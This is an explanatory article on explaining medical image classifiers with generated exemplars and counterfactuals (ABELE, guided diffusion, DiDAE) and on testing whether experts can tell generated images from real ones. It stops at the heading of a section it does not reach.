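# Explanations built from generated examples that experts cannot tell from real ones

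## Explaining a decision by example, with real cases and with generated ones

An example-based explanation accounts for an AI system's decision by showing other cases, some that the system decided the same way and some that it decided differently. Doctors do something similar when they justify a diagnosis by recalling an earlier patient. Some recent systems, many of them built for medical images, show artificial cases created for the explanation by a generative model, which is software that has learned from many real images how to produce new ones.

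Suppose a doctor photographs a dark spot on a patient's skin and gives the photograph to a program, which labels it "melanoma", a skin cancer that can spread and kill. Below the photograph, the screen shows five artificial images. Four show similar spots, also labelled melanoma, and the fifth shows a spot that looks much like the patient's but is labelled a benign mole. *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) describes a working interface of this kind, built on an explainer called ABELE, and one of its illustrations sets a melanoma beside an artificial mole like the fifth image. The conclusions the doctor can draw from the five images depend on where they came from and what they represent.

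### Classifiers, generators and explanations after the fact

The program that returned the label is a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. This one learned eight diagnoses from about 20,000 photographs in a public collection of 25,331, and its developers held back the rest to test it. For a new photograph, it computes a score for each diagnosis and returns the diagnosis with the highest score. It computes these scores using millions of numerical settings, and nobody can tell the reasons for a diagnosis by reading them.

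The generator is a second model, trained to produce images that resemble the ones in its training data. In *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained the generator and the classifier separately, partly to show that their explainer (the whole procedure that turns a decision into something a person can look at) could work with a classifier built by someone else. The drawback is that the generator's training includes no information about why the classifier decides as it does. The two models interact only when the explainer passes a generated image to the classifier and reads the label.

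Such an explanation is called "post hoc" because it comes after the fact. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, use the term for methods applied to a model that is already trained, as opposed to models that decide by comparison with stored examples, where the explanation is part of the decision process. The difference matters to the doctor because the five pictures played no part in the diagnosis, and the classifier would have returned "melanoma" without the generator.

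The four artificial melanomas are exemplars, images similar to the patient's that the classifier puts in the same class. The artificial mole is a counter-exemplar, a similar image that the classifier puts in a different class. A counterfactual is stricter than a counter-exemplar because it must be a copy of the case at hand, changed as little as possible to make the classifier put it in a different class. For the patient's spot, it might be the same image with only the border made more even.

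The standard illustration has nothing to do with images. A bank's software refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that it would have granted the loan at £45,000. The example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who proposed such statements as a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected without exposing the inner workings of the software. In their general form, certain variables had certain values and the system returned one score; had those variables taken other values while everything else stayed the same, it would have returned another. The ideal counterfactual describes the "closest possible world" in which the outcome changes. As a calculation, the search looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

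λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original case, f(x′) is the system's output for the altered one, y′ is the output the search is aiming for, d measures how far the altered case has moved from the original, and λ sets how much weight the changed decision gets against the size of the alteration.

Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual describes what the decider believes, which need not match reality. Their example is someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. It would be accurate to explain that this extra trust would vanish if the person had been born under another sign, but the explanation would not support astrology. The warning applies equally to the skin lesion.

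### Why developers generate examples instead of retrieving them

The obvious alternative is to search an archive for real patients whose lesions resemble this one. Developers have three main reasons for not relying on this search alone.

Archives seldom contain the comparison a counterfactual needs, which is the same case with one thing changed and the opposite outcome. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) examined 20 widely used datasets, all tables of recorded features such as weight or income. They paired every case with the cases that received the opposite decision and counted the features that differed. They defined a good counterfactual as one that differs in only one or two features. In 19 of the 20 datasets, fewer than 1% of pairs met that definition, and in most datasets nearly all pairs differed in five or more features. Exact matching is a strict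 test for measured quantities, since 80.0 kg and 80.1 kg count as different, but the proportion of good pairs typically stayed very low even when they treated values within 1% of each other as equal.

The figure is easy to misread because it is a share of pairs, not of cases. The one exception, a dataset on blood alcohol, reached only 1.5%, but that is about 285,000 good pairs among 9,291 cases, so many drinkers in it may have had a very similar case on the other side of the limit. Good pairs are probably rarer among photographs than in tables. Two pictures of skin differ in lighting, angle, hair and skin tone, even apart from the lesions. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that medical archives rarely contain the same organ both healthy and diseased.

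Privacy is another reason to show generated cases instead of real ones. It is a concern for any explanation that displays real records, according to the review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A medical image can still identify a patient after the name is removed. Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, cite work that re-identified people from brain scans and chest X-rays. Simple ways of disguising images work badly. In *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis*, Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso (2021) blurred photographs of eyes from a database of 115 patients, some of whom had glaucoma. Recognition software identified the right patient in 90% of the original images and 19% of the most heavily blurred ones. The heaviest blur also removed most signs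 of disease, lowering the score for detecting glaucoma, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 88% to 33%.

A generator can do better, but the same experiment shows that generated images are not necessarily anonymous. The researchers also tried a generative model that replaces the patient's identity with another person's. The software then recognised the original patient in only 0.5% of images, but in 75% it recognised the person whose identity the model had used, so the method protected one patient by exposing another. Montenegro and Cardoso later designed a generator that invents an identity instead and leaves the medical features in place. Its images fall between real and generated examples, because each is still based on a real patient with a real disease.

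Developers also turn to generation because some diseases are rare. An archive may hold thousands of photographs of ordinary moles but only a handful of some unusual lesion, too few to find one that resembles the patient's. A generator can produce as many examples as needed, but it learned from the same archive and is weakest on the lesions with the fewest photographs. Metta and colleagues tested how closely their generator could reproduce a photograph after compressing it, and the average error ranged from 0.08 for the most common class of lesion to 0.24 for the rarest. Rarity is therefore a weaker reason to use generation than it first appears, because the extra pictures contain no new observations of the disease.

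### What retrieval keeps

A retrieved example comes from a real patient whom someone examined and diagnosed, in the best case after a biopsy. The patient's record may also show what happened next. A doctor who doubts the example can look it up. Poché and colleagues give two further advantages: a real image is plausible by definition, and showing it does not require using one model to explain another.

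The artificial melanomas on the doctor's screen have no independent diagnosis. They are labelled "melanoma" because the classifier whose judgement is in question assigned that label, so four exemplars that agree with the classifier are not independent evidence that it is right. On photographs that its developers had held back, the classifier found 84% of cases, averaged so that rare diagnoses count as much as common ones. The figure fell to 49% on the official test set of the competition for which they built it, and they attribute the drop at least partly to images outside the eight diagnoses it had learned.

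Retrieving real cases also has problems. Where the archive is sparse, even the nearest real case may differ a lot from the patient's. The viewer may also misread why two cases are similar. Poché and colleagues imagine two objects that are both red and round, where the person assumes the model matched them by colour when it actually used shape. Generated examples share this second problem. For images, then, the choice is between real cases that differ from the patient's in many ways and artificial ones that differ in few but depend on a second model to generate them. The real case is better evidence for questions about the disease, while the artificial one is useful for questions about the classifier, provided the generator has not distorted the answer.

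### Validity, realism, closeness and faithfulness

The quality of a generated example depends on four properties, three of which have fairly exact definitions. In *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) write them as conditions that a counterfactual must meet at the same time.

Validity means that, for the generated example, the classifier gives the intended class a higher probability than any other. The artificial mole is valid if the classifier labels it a mole. Closeness means that the distance between the example and the original case is below a chosen limit. Realism means that the example's probability under the distribution of real data is above a chosen threshold.

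Without the realism condition, the definition of a counterfactual would also cover adversarial examples, which are images with changes, often too slight for a person to notice, that push a classifier into a wrong answer. An adversarial example is valid and close, so in the scheme of Vaeth and colleagues only its low realism separates it from a counterfactual. Nobody knows the true distribution of skin lesions, so in practice the researchers substitute the distribution that a generative model has learned. Whether a picture counts as realistic then depends on the generator, which is one reason to have people look at the pictures as well.

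An example is faithful if it shows what the classifier relied on. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, a thesis on explanations written in words, Ambsdorf (2022) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. The thesis notes that a convincing explanation can describe factors that had no effect on the decision. Such explanations are most dangerous where people act on them, as in medicine, one of the thesis's examples. Ambsdorf also reports the view that faithfulness comes in degrees, so a single counter-example is not enough to reject a method.

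A small experiment shows why the first three properties do not guarantee the fourth. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits and asked three methods to turn a nine into a seven. One returned an image almost indistinguishable from the nine, and another returned something that resembled an adversarial example. The third searched with the help of a generative model and produced by far the most convincing seven. The classifier assigned a very high probability of "seven" to all three, so they could not be ranked by validity. The most convincing picture also depended most on a second model, so it might show how sevens look without showing how this classifier recognises them.

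Kelly and colleagues raise the same objection to generated medical images and don't use a generator. Their method finds a similar archive image that the classifier called diseased, works out which of its pixels were enough for that decision, and shifts a patch of the patient's image towards those pixel values until the label changes. The result may not look like any disease. They accept this because someone checking the classifier needs to know if a meaningless smudge can change a diagnosis. Such an image would be of little use to a doctor who wants to learn what separates a melanoma from a mole.

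"Fidelity" has several meanings in this literature. Vaeth and colleagues use it to mean realism, while other papers use it to mean faithfulness. Altmeyer and colleagues use it more narrowly to mean agreement with the classifier's output, which every valid counterfactual has automatically. A claim of "high-fidelity explanations" may therefore mean only that the images look realistic.

### Three separate questions

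The doctor can ask three questions about the five pictures. The first is whether a person or software can recognise them as generated, which tests with expert viewers and detection software can answer. The second is whether they reflect what the classifier responded to in this patient's photograph, which experiments on the classifier can answer. The third is whether they help show if the spot is a melanoma, and answering that requires medical evidence from outside both models.

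A generator could produce an image of a melanoma that every dermatologist takes for a photograph but that resembles the patient's lesion only in features the classifier ignores. Such an image would not explain the classifier's decision. Another generated image could isolate exactly what influenced the classifier's output and reveal that it was a surgeon's ink mark. That explanation would be faithful to the classifier, but the diagnosis would still lack support. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) recounts that ink marks have raised melanoma scores in a certified system.

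## How the examples are generated

How an explainer generates an example affects what we can learn from it about the classifier. ABELE, the explainer used in the skin-lesion screen, generates many images that resemble the patient's photograph and then has the classifier label them. Classifier-guided diffusion uses the classifier's output to adjust each image while generating it. Some methods don't use the classifier at all, although their images can look just as convincing.

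### ABELE

*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) introduced ABELE using small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes and everyday things such as cars and cats. Metta and colleagues adapted it to skin photographs from the 2019 ISIC challenge, the competition for which they had built their classifier. In both versions, the generator is an adversarial autoencoder made of three neural networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, a decoder rebuilds an image from such a list, and a discriminator gives each list a score between 0 and 1.

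During training, the encoder and decoder learn to reproduce real photographs with as little error as possible. The discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's lists of numbers from lists drawn at random from a fixed distribution, while the encoder learns to produce lists that the discriminator can't distinguish from the random ones. After training, a list drawn at random from that distribution should decode into a plausible image, even though the list matches no photograph. Researchers call the space of all such lists the latent space, and each number in a list a latent feature. The skin-lesion version reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 in all, to 256 latent features.

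To explain one decision, ABELE works through five steps:

1. The encoder turns the patient's photograph into its list of latent features.
2. The explainer creates a set of similar lists, called neighbours. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the candidates and keeps those that score best, and it looks for neighbours on both sides of the classifier's decision.
3. The discriminator scores each neighbour, and the explainer discards those below a threshold, by default 0.5. The decoder turns the others into images, and the classifier labels them.
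4. The explainer fits a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the latent features, that reproduces the classifier's labels in this neighbourhood as well as it can. The path that the patient's own list takes through the tree becomes a rule. The paths that lead to a different label while breaking the fewest conditions of that rule become counter-rules.
5. The explainer draws new random lists. Those that satisfy the rule decode into exemplars, and those that satisfy a counter-rule decode into counter-exemplars.

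Metta and colleagues show the output for a photograph that the classifier labelled a melanocytic nevus (an ordinary mole). The classifier gave the same label to 41 of the neighbours. It labelled 26 benign keratosis, 18 basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), 11 dermatofibroma and 4 actinic keratosis. The rule for "nevus" has six conditions, including that feature 7 is above −1.01 and feature 99 is at most 0.07. The counter-rule has only one condition, which is that feature 7 is −1.01 or less, and its label is basal cell carcinoma. As Metta and colleagues acknowledge, these rules give a person no accessible information, since the features are just positions in a list, so the doctor has to work out from the pictures what feature 7 does.

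Anyone who knows what digits look like can quickly say how two images of them differ. For an image of a nine in the original experiments, the exemplars included shapes very close to a four that the classifier still labelled a nine because the top of the loop was closed. In the counter-exemplars, a gap in the loop turned the nine into a four, and a lower part that was too thin turned it into a seven. Skin lesions differ in colour, texture and outline all at once, so two viewers may describe the same pair of images differently.

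The tree learns only from the labels in the neighbourhood, and none of the neighbours was labelled "melanoma", so the tree could not contain a counter-rule for melanoma. A doctor wondering whether this mole might be a melanoma would instead see a comparison with basal cell carcinoma, because the comparison depends on which neighbours the generator happened to produce.

Another weakness is that the tree replaces the classifier in the fourth step. Guidotti and colleagues measured how often the tree agreed with the classifier and compared it with LIME, a widely used explainer that fits a simple linear model to partly obscured copies of an image. When the classifier was a neural network, LIME's model agreed with it slightly more often than the tree did, although the tree's agreement varied less from image to image. For the fifth step, they describe a check by the discriminator but no second query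 to the classifier. A builder who follows the description literally could show an exemplar that satisfies the tree's rule but that the classifier would label differently. Running the classifier on every finished image prevents this and takes little computation.

ABELE also produces a map of which areas of the photograph matter. For each pixel, it takes the median difference between the photograph and the exemplars. Because only the exemplars have been through the decoder, any detail that the decoder cannot reproduce may also appear as a difference. The generator's reconstruction error therefore affects the map as well as the pictures, and probably affects the map of a rare lesion most.

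Metta and colleagues' first attempts to train the generator failed, mostly because of mode collapse, in which a generator produces the same few images whatever the input. They started again with images of 7 by 7 pixels and doubled the size in stages to 224 by 224, so that the networks learned the overall shape of a lesion before its details. They also added noise to the training images and let the discriminator compare whole batches, which makes repetition easier to detect. These measures greatly reduced the collapse. Builders should still test for it, because a doctor who sees four nearly identical exemplars may conclude that all melanomas of this kind look alike.

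### From progressive exaggeration to guided diffusion

ABELE's generator does not learn from the classifier. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* introduced an older approach that trains the generator on the classifier's output. This approach produces a series of images in which the probability of a diagnosis gradually changes from one extreme to the other. In *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023) developed it for chest X-rays with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones.

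The user chooses what probability the classifier should assign, anywhere between 0 and 1, and the generator alters the X-ray to match. Training penalises the generator for images that do not resemble X-rays and for images that the classifier does not score at the requested probability. It also requires the generator to return the original image when the user requests the original probability. A further penalty helps preserve pacemakers and other devices, because a GAN of this type may drop small or uncommon details, and a missing pacemaker could mislead a radiologist about what had changed.

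Once trained, the generator can handle new X-rays immediately, but it works for only one classifier and must be retrained if that classifier is replaced. *DISSECT* (2021) also points out that the method finds only one path from one decision to the other. If either of two separate changes would reverse a diagnosis, the viewer sees a single series of images showing one of them and may never learn of the other.

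Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that the field has since moved rapidly towards diffusion models and their close relatives. To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to real images in small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the steps. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. With classifier guidance, the explainer also calculates at every step which small changes to the image would most increase the classifier's probability for the intended class, and shifts the image that way.

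Vaeth and colleagues built their version on their conditions of validity, closeness and realism, the last of which rules out adversarial examples. To turn the conditions into a search, they look among the images x′ that the generator can produce for the one that maximises

λ p(y′ | x′) − d(x, x′)

where p(y′ | x′) is the probability that the classifier gives to the intended class y′, d is the distance from the original image x, and λ sets how much the probability counts against the distance. It is the same trade-off that Wachter and colleagues proposed for loan decisions, except that the search now covers only images from the generator. Realism has no term of its own, because the method assumes that whatever the generator produces is realistic.

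In practice the explainer cannot compare all possible images, so it applies the trade-off during denoising. If μ is the image that the diffusion model would move to next by itself, the guided version moves to

μ + Σ ∇[λ log p(y′ | x̂) − ‖x̂ − x‖₁]

Here x̂ is the model's current estimate of the finished image, ‖x̂ − x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between its pixel values and the original's, ∇ gives the direction in which the bracketed expression increases fastest, and Σ scales the adjustment to the amount of noise at that step. The explainer uses x̂ because the classifier was trained on clean images and would be unreliable on noisy ones. At each step, the diffusion model moves the image towards realism, the classifier moves it towards the new label, and the distance term moves it back towards the original.

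The classifier's guidance can change direction erratically from one step to the next. One earlier method added a second, more stable classifier to help with the guidance. This makes the images smoother but weakens the explanation, because the second classifier also influences what changes. Vaeth and colleagues instead use the classifier they want to explain and smooth its steps with ADAM, a standard optimisation method that adjusts the size of each step.

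The researchers tested each part of the method by removing it. They started with 64-by-64-pixel portraits of celebrities without glasses and generated counterfactuals that a classifier should label as wearing glasses. The full method produced faces with glasses, and the classifier's average confidence in the new label was 99.5%. Without the distance term, confidence was just as high, but the average distance from the original rose from 0.6 to 4.7 and the faces no longer resembled the original people. Without the classifier term, the faces stayed close to the originals, but average confidence fell to about 50%.

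Vaeth and colleagues also made adversarial examples by changing the pixels directly, without the diffusion model. The classifier labelled these faces as wearing glasses, although no person could see a change. To measure realism, they calculated how many more bits per pixel value each image would need than the original under a compression scheme based on the diffusion model, since improbable images need more. The adversarial portraits needed 1.1 more bits and the counterfactuals 0.4 fewer, so the measure clearly separated them. For artificial scenes with sports balls, adversarial examples needed 0.4 more bits and counterfactuals 0.3 more, a difference smaller than the variation among the counterfactuals. Anyone could still tell the two apart by eye, because footballs had visibly disappeared from the counterfactuals. An automatic realism score can therefore miss whether a change is visible,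 which is what distinguishes an explanation from an adversarial example, and a builder should not use it as the only filter.

### How a hidden setting chooses the picture

Suppose the generator produces two altered versions of the doctor's melanoma photograph, and the classifier labels both as moles. Candidate A is a distance of 0.10 from the original photograph, and the classifier gives "mole" a probability of 0.55. Candidate B is a distance of 0.40 from the original, and the probability is 0.95.

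| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.175 | 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.075 | A |
| λ = 1 | 1 × 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 | 1 × 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 | B |

The choice switches at λ = 0.75. Below that value, the doctor sees a slight alteration that only just reverses the label, which suggests that the diagnosis was borderline. Above it, the doctor sees a lesion that looks quite different and may conclude that only a large change would have reversed the diagnosis. Both pictures are accurate about the classifier, but the doctor's impression depends on the value of λ that a developer chose, possibly for another purpose.

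Smaller technical decisions have the same effect. The guidance step uses the logarithm of the probability instead of the probability itself, which moves the point where the choice switches between the two candidates to about λ = 0.55. At λ = 0.6, one version of the formula would choose A and the other B. Changing the units so that every distance doubled would move the original switching point from 0.75 to 1.5. A value of λ therefore means little unless the builder also records the formula and the distance measure.

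Vaeth and colleagues found that the effect was visible but mild. They generated counterfactuals for one portrait at λ values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The classifier labelled all four as wearing glasses, with confidence between 96% and 99.9%, while the distance from the original rose from 0.37 to 0.50. The glasses were hardest to recognise at the lowest λ. Glasses are a clear-cut feature, and λ may matter more for lesions, where one diagnosis can change gradually into another.

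### How closely the classifier is involved

Generation methods differ most in how much the classifier contributes to the picture. The table orders them from the closest involvement to none.

| Method | What decides the change | Where the classifier comes in | Access the builder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided diffusion (Vaeth and colleagues) | The classifier's pull, balanced against distance | At every step of generation | Internal calculations |
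| Progressive exaggeration (Singla and colleagues) | A generator trained on the classifier's output | Throughout training | Internal calculations |
| DiDAE (Bender and colleagues) | A simple stand-in for the classifier | Checks the finished images when ranking features | Outputs only |
| ABELE (Guidotti and colleagues) | Variation around the image, sorted by a decision tree | Labels the neighbours | Labels only |
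| Concept settings (Rahman and colleagues) | A person who sets one visual feature | Scores the finished images | Outputs only |
| General-purpose image model | A text prompt | Nowhere | None |

Using the classifier to steer the generation lets it influence the picture directly, but risks exploiting its quirks. Bender and colleagues compared several steered methods on portraits. The strongest, SCE, reversed the classifier's decision more often than their own method, but often by adding masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face. Steering is also slow. On microscope images of tissue, three steered methods took between half a minute and a minute per counterfactual on one graphics processor, while DiDAE took about three seconds. A doctor could wait three seconds during an appointment, but would probably need to prepare several images beforehand if each took a minute.

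DiDAE is fast because it searches without the classifier. It uses an existing image model to describe the photograph as a combination of many separate features, changes one feature at a time, and generates each new image with a diffusion model. A linear formula that approximates the classifier predicts which changes will reverse the decision. The method runs the real classifier on the finished images when it ranks the features by importance.

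One of Bender and colleagues' experiments shows why that check is necessary. They trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats, using photographs arranged so that jets of water indicated the type of boat. The formula predicted that changing the water-jet feature would reverse the decision in 444 images. The decision reversed in only 109 of the finished images, and a further check confirmed that the intended feature had changed in 92 of those. For another feature, which an automatic labelling tool had named "hertfordshire", the formula predicted 309 reversals, the second-highest number, but only 4 passed both checks. If the predictions had not been checked with the real classifier, the explanation would have given great weight to a feature that hardly mattered. ABELE's decision tree approximates its classifier in a similar way, so the tree's predictions need the same check.

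When the classifier is used as a filter, it can only accept or reject the candidates it receives. If it relies on an ink mark but the generator never draws ink marks, the filter will pass pictures of other things, and the ink will not appear in the explanation.

Rahman and colleagues let a person choose what changes in an image. Their diffusion model has a setting for each of seven features that dermatologists score when they assess a lesion, and the classifier receives only the finished image. This suits an auditor with a specific question, such as whether more pigmentation raises the melanoma score. RoentMod, which adds a chosen disease to a chest X-ray, serves a similar purpose. However, changing one setting can alter more than one feature. When Rahman and colleagues turned up pigmentation, a separate model that scored the images measured a rise of 3.2 standard deviations in pigmentation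 and 7.2 in blue-whitish veil, another sign of melanoma. If the classifier's score rises after such a change, either feature may be responsible.

The generator also changed the images' colour unintentionally. At first, about four in five of its typical melanoma and benign images had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real photographs. Rahman and colleagues traced this to the colour of the random noise from which generation starts, and after they corrected it, the share fell to between 7% and 13%. Without the correction, a colour-sensitive classifier could have responded to the colour shift, and the response would have been wrongly attributed to a medical feature in the audit.

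General-purpose image models are at the far end. A developer could give such a model the patient's photograph and ask for "the same lesion as a benign mole". The result may be the most realistic of all, but it illustrates only what the image model has learned to associate with those words. The picture could be identical for two classifiers that both output "melanoma", even if one had relied on the lesion's border and the other on an ink mark. Asking the image model to show "why the classifier decided this" would not help, because it has no access to the classifier. Bender and colleagues note that edits made by unCLIP, an earlier system that edits images from text, also have no link to a classifier's decision, and Singla and colleagues say the same of GANs that translate normal X-rays into abnormal ones.

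Running the classifier on the edited picture partly solves this problem. If the label changes, the picture is at least valid, and if it doesn't, the developer learns that the requested change was not enough. But the choice of what to change still came from the prompt, and the image model may have altered the lighting or the skin as well as the lesion. Such a picture can fairly illustrate a diagnosis in a textbook or patient leaflet, but it would mislead readers if it were presented as the reason for a classifier's decision.

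### Choices for the builder

Retrieved examples are better evidence than generated ones for questions about the disease, as the previous section explained, but the choice also depends on how many examples are shown. Guidotti and colleagues could not arrange a study with people, so they tested how well a set of examples represented its classes by giving each new image the label of the most similar example. With one to four examples, ABELE's generated images gave more accurate labels than images retrieved from the archive by two selection methods. With more examples, one of the retrieval methods did better. This favours generated examples for small sets and retrieved ones for larger sets, but it is weak evidence for medicine, because the images showed digits, clothes and everyday things, and the test measured how well examples represent a class rather than how well they explain one decision.

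Kelly and colleagues offer a middle option between the two, since their counterfactuals borrow pixel values from a real archive image and need no generator. Their method also returns nothing if it cannot change the label within a set distance. Builders who use a generator should allow the same outcome, since a blank result is more informative than an image that meets the target only because the software loosened its limits.

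A doctor can compare an edited copy of the patient's image directly with the original, because everything except the relevant change should stay the same. This requires a generator that can reproduce the original accurately. Bender and colleagues describe one technique for recovering the starting point of an existing image that smooths away fine detail, and another that reproduces the image exactly. A builder can test the generator by having it copy the image without any edits. Any differences in that copy come from the generator and would otherwise look like part of the explanation.

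New images, such as ABELE's exemplars, suit a viewer who wants to know what range of lesions the classifier labels melanoma, but they differ from the patient's lesion in too many ways to isolate a reason for its label. Vaeth and colleagues' method falls between generating a new image and altering the original. Earlier diffusion methods started from a partly noisy version of the original, which keeps the result similar to it. Theirs starts from pure noise to allow more varied results and relies on the distance term to pull the image back toward the original.

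A single counterfactual is quick to read, but it can mix several changes together. Bender and colleagues describe a classifier for blond hair trained on portraits in which blondness was correlated with being female. A method that makes only one counterfactual per portrait changed the hair, make-up and apparent sex together, so nobody could tell which had mattered. Separate counterfactuals for each feature show which one mattered, but they give the reader more pictures to look at. Vaeth and colleagues suggest adding an "affirmative" example, made by altering the counterfactual until the classifier returns to its original label. In their portraits, the glasses appear in one image and disappear in the next, which helps confirm that the glasses made the difference.

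Someone must also decide which of the many possible images to show. If developers choose by eye, they can remove broken images, but each removal makes the explainer look more reliable than it is. Bender and colleagues chose four portraits for their main comparison because their method had reversed the decision in each, and they printed the full random sample of sixteen in an appendix. A selection rule fixed in advance is repeatable and easier to audit, though it can hide a choice such as the value of λ. Vaeth and colleagues raise the possibility of letting the viewer choose, with the classifier's confidence and the distance displayed beside each picture, and Kelly and colleagues' method lets a clinician pick the part of the image to alter. But a doctor who already suspects a melanoma can keep adjusting until a picture supports that suspicion. In the worked example, the simplest remedy is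 to show both candidates with their probabilities and distances, so the doctor can see that a small change barely reverses the label and a larger one reverses it by a wide margin.

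## How to test whether experts can tell generated cases from real ones

Researchers usually test whether generated images can pass for real ones with a visual Turing test, in which people look at a mixture of both and say which is which. The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a questioner could tell its written answers from a person's. In medicine the judges are mostly specialists, called readers because radiologists speak of "reading" an image. Each decision in setting up the test can raise or lower the score, so you can learn little about the generator from the final percentage alone.

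### Choosing and matching the images

If researchers pick the best-looking images by hand, the score partly reflects how well they choose convincing ones. Park, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis*, avoided this by using 150 CT slices straight from the generator. A colleague with no other part in the assessment drew 150 real slices at random. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, were studying fraud, so they selected images as a forger would. They made an average of five to ten attempts at each forged figure and discarded the failures. Their results therefore apply only to forgeries that someone judged good enough to keep.

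Sodmann, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images*, removed the generated pictures of the bowel that showed no polyp, then drew 20 at random from the rest. This filtering fits their plan to use the images for teaching, where someone would check each one anyway. Likewise, the images used to test an explainer should go through exactly the same selection as the images the doctor sees.

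The choice of real images matters too. Park and colleagues took theirs from similar scanners with similar settings, and suspect this uniformity helped the readers recognise the real images. They suggest adding real scans from hospitals the readers don't know.

Readers can also spot generated images by differences unrelated to how well the generator draws anatomy. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, the real X-rays were JPG files, which lose some detail, and the generated ones were PNG files, which keep all of it. The difference may have been invisible at high quality, but using one format would have ruled it out as a clue. Sodmann and colleagues hid the file names, but could not rule out that readers went by sharpness or by reflections on the bowel wall. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are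 indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) describes a stricter approach for portraits, in which the researchers specified everything except the face to match an original photograph, so that viewers had to judge the face.

However, shrinking all the images to match can hide small defects, which makes the generated ones harder to spot. In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists X-rays of 256 by 256 pixels, while clinical images are at least 2,048 pixels on each side. A test of ABELE's 224-pixel skin lesions would likewise support claims only about small images.

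Mixing several generators in one test introduces contrast bias, because a mediocre image looks real after some obviously artificial ones. Sodmann and colleagues used a single generator for this reason. They criticise an earlier study in which two readers saw 100 images of real polyps and 100 images from each of three generators. The readers judged 90% and 82% of the best generator's images to be real, but perhaps only because the other two generators were worse. Wang and colleagues' test is open to the same objection. They mixed X-rays generated from text alone with X-rays made by altering a real one, and the cruder text-only images may have made the altered ones look more real. A builder who wants to compare generators can give each one its own group of readers.

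### What the readers know and see

Readers who know that some images are generated will look for flaws that other readers may never think to check for. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) tested both situations with members of the public in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. When asked directly, participants caught 72% of fake videos with computer-generated voices. In a separate experiment, participants were asked only what came to mind, and they voiced suspicion about 32% of fake videos and 6% of real ones. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports a similar gap among radiologists. Only 7 of 17 noticed that a set of X-rays included generated ones, but once the radiologists knew, they judged 75% of images correctly in one set and 70% in another.

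Hiding the test's purpose from readers makes it more like ordinary clinical work, whereas telling them makes it more like an audit. Researchers can hide the purpose from each reader only once. They must also decide whether to train the readers first. Park and colleagues showed two of their radiologists typical flaws in generated images, such as blood vessels that followed bizarre paths, and tested them again. The two radiologists' accuracy rose from about 60% to 67%, but they were judging the same 300 images, so memory may have helped.

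The share of generated cases affects participants' answers even when they don't know the share. Groh and colleagues showed each participant 20 speeches, of which either 4 or 16 were fake. Participants who saw 16 fakes were right about real speeches 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw 4, and right about fake ones 5.8 points less often. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. The extra fakes made participants more inclined to answer "real", perhaps because they expected a more even mix and so held back from answering "fake". Generated images made up 80% of Wang and colleagues' test and half of Sodmann and colleagues' test.

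Most tests show one image at a time, so each reader must decide how suspicious an image has to look before it counts as generated. Testers can instead show a real and a generated image side by side and ask which is generated. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that this removes the need for a threshold, because the reader picks the more suspicious of the two. Wang and colleagues again showed each reader the altered X-rays that the reader had missed, this time each beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The readers picked out 82% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

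Wang and colleagues point out that doctors seldom have a real image for comparison. Counterfactuals are an exception because they normally appear next to the patient's own image, so a side-by-side test suits them better than it suits free-standing exemplars. However, the display must not reveal which image is real. In *Simultaneous synthesis of perfusion and ventilation images from CT* (2026), four physicians scored generated lung images beside the real ones, with each image labeled as generated or real. Their scores measure how closely the images resembled each other, but can't show whether anyone could have told them apart.

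Researchers should also record how confident readers are in each answer. Sodmann and colleagues asked readers to rate their confidence as high or low and timed their decisions. Readers were less confident about generated polyps and took longer on answers they were unsure of.

### Separating skill from caution

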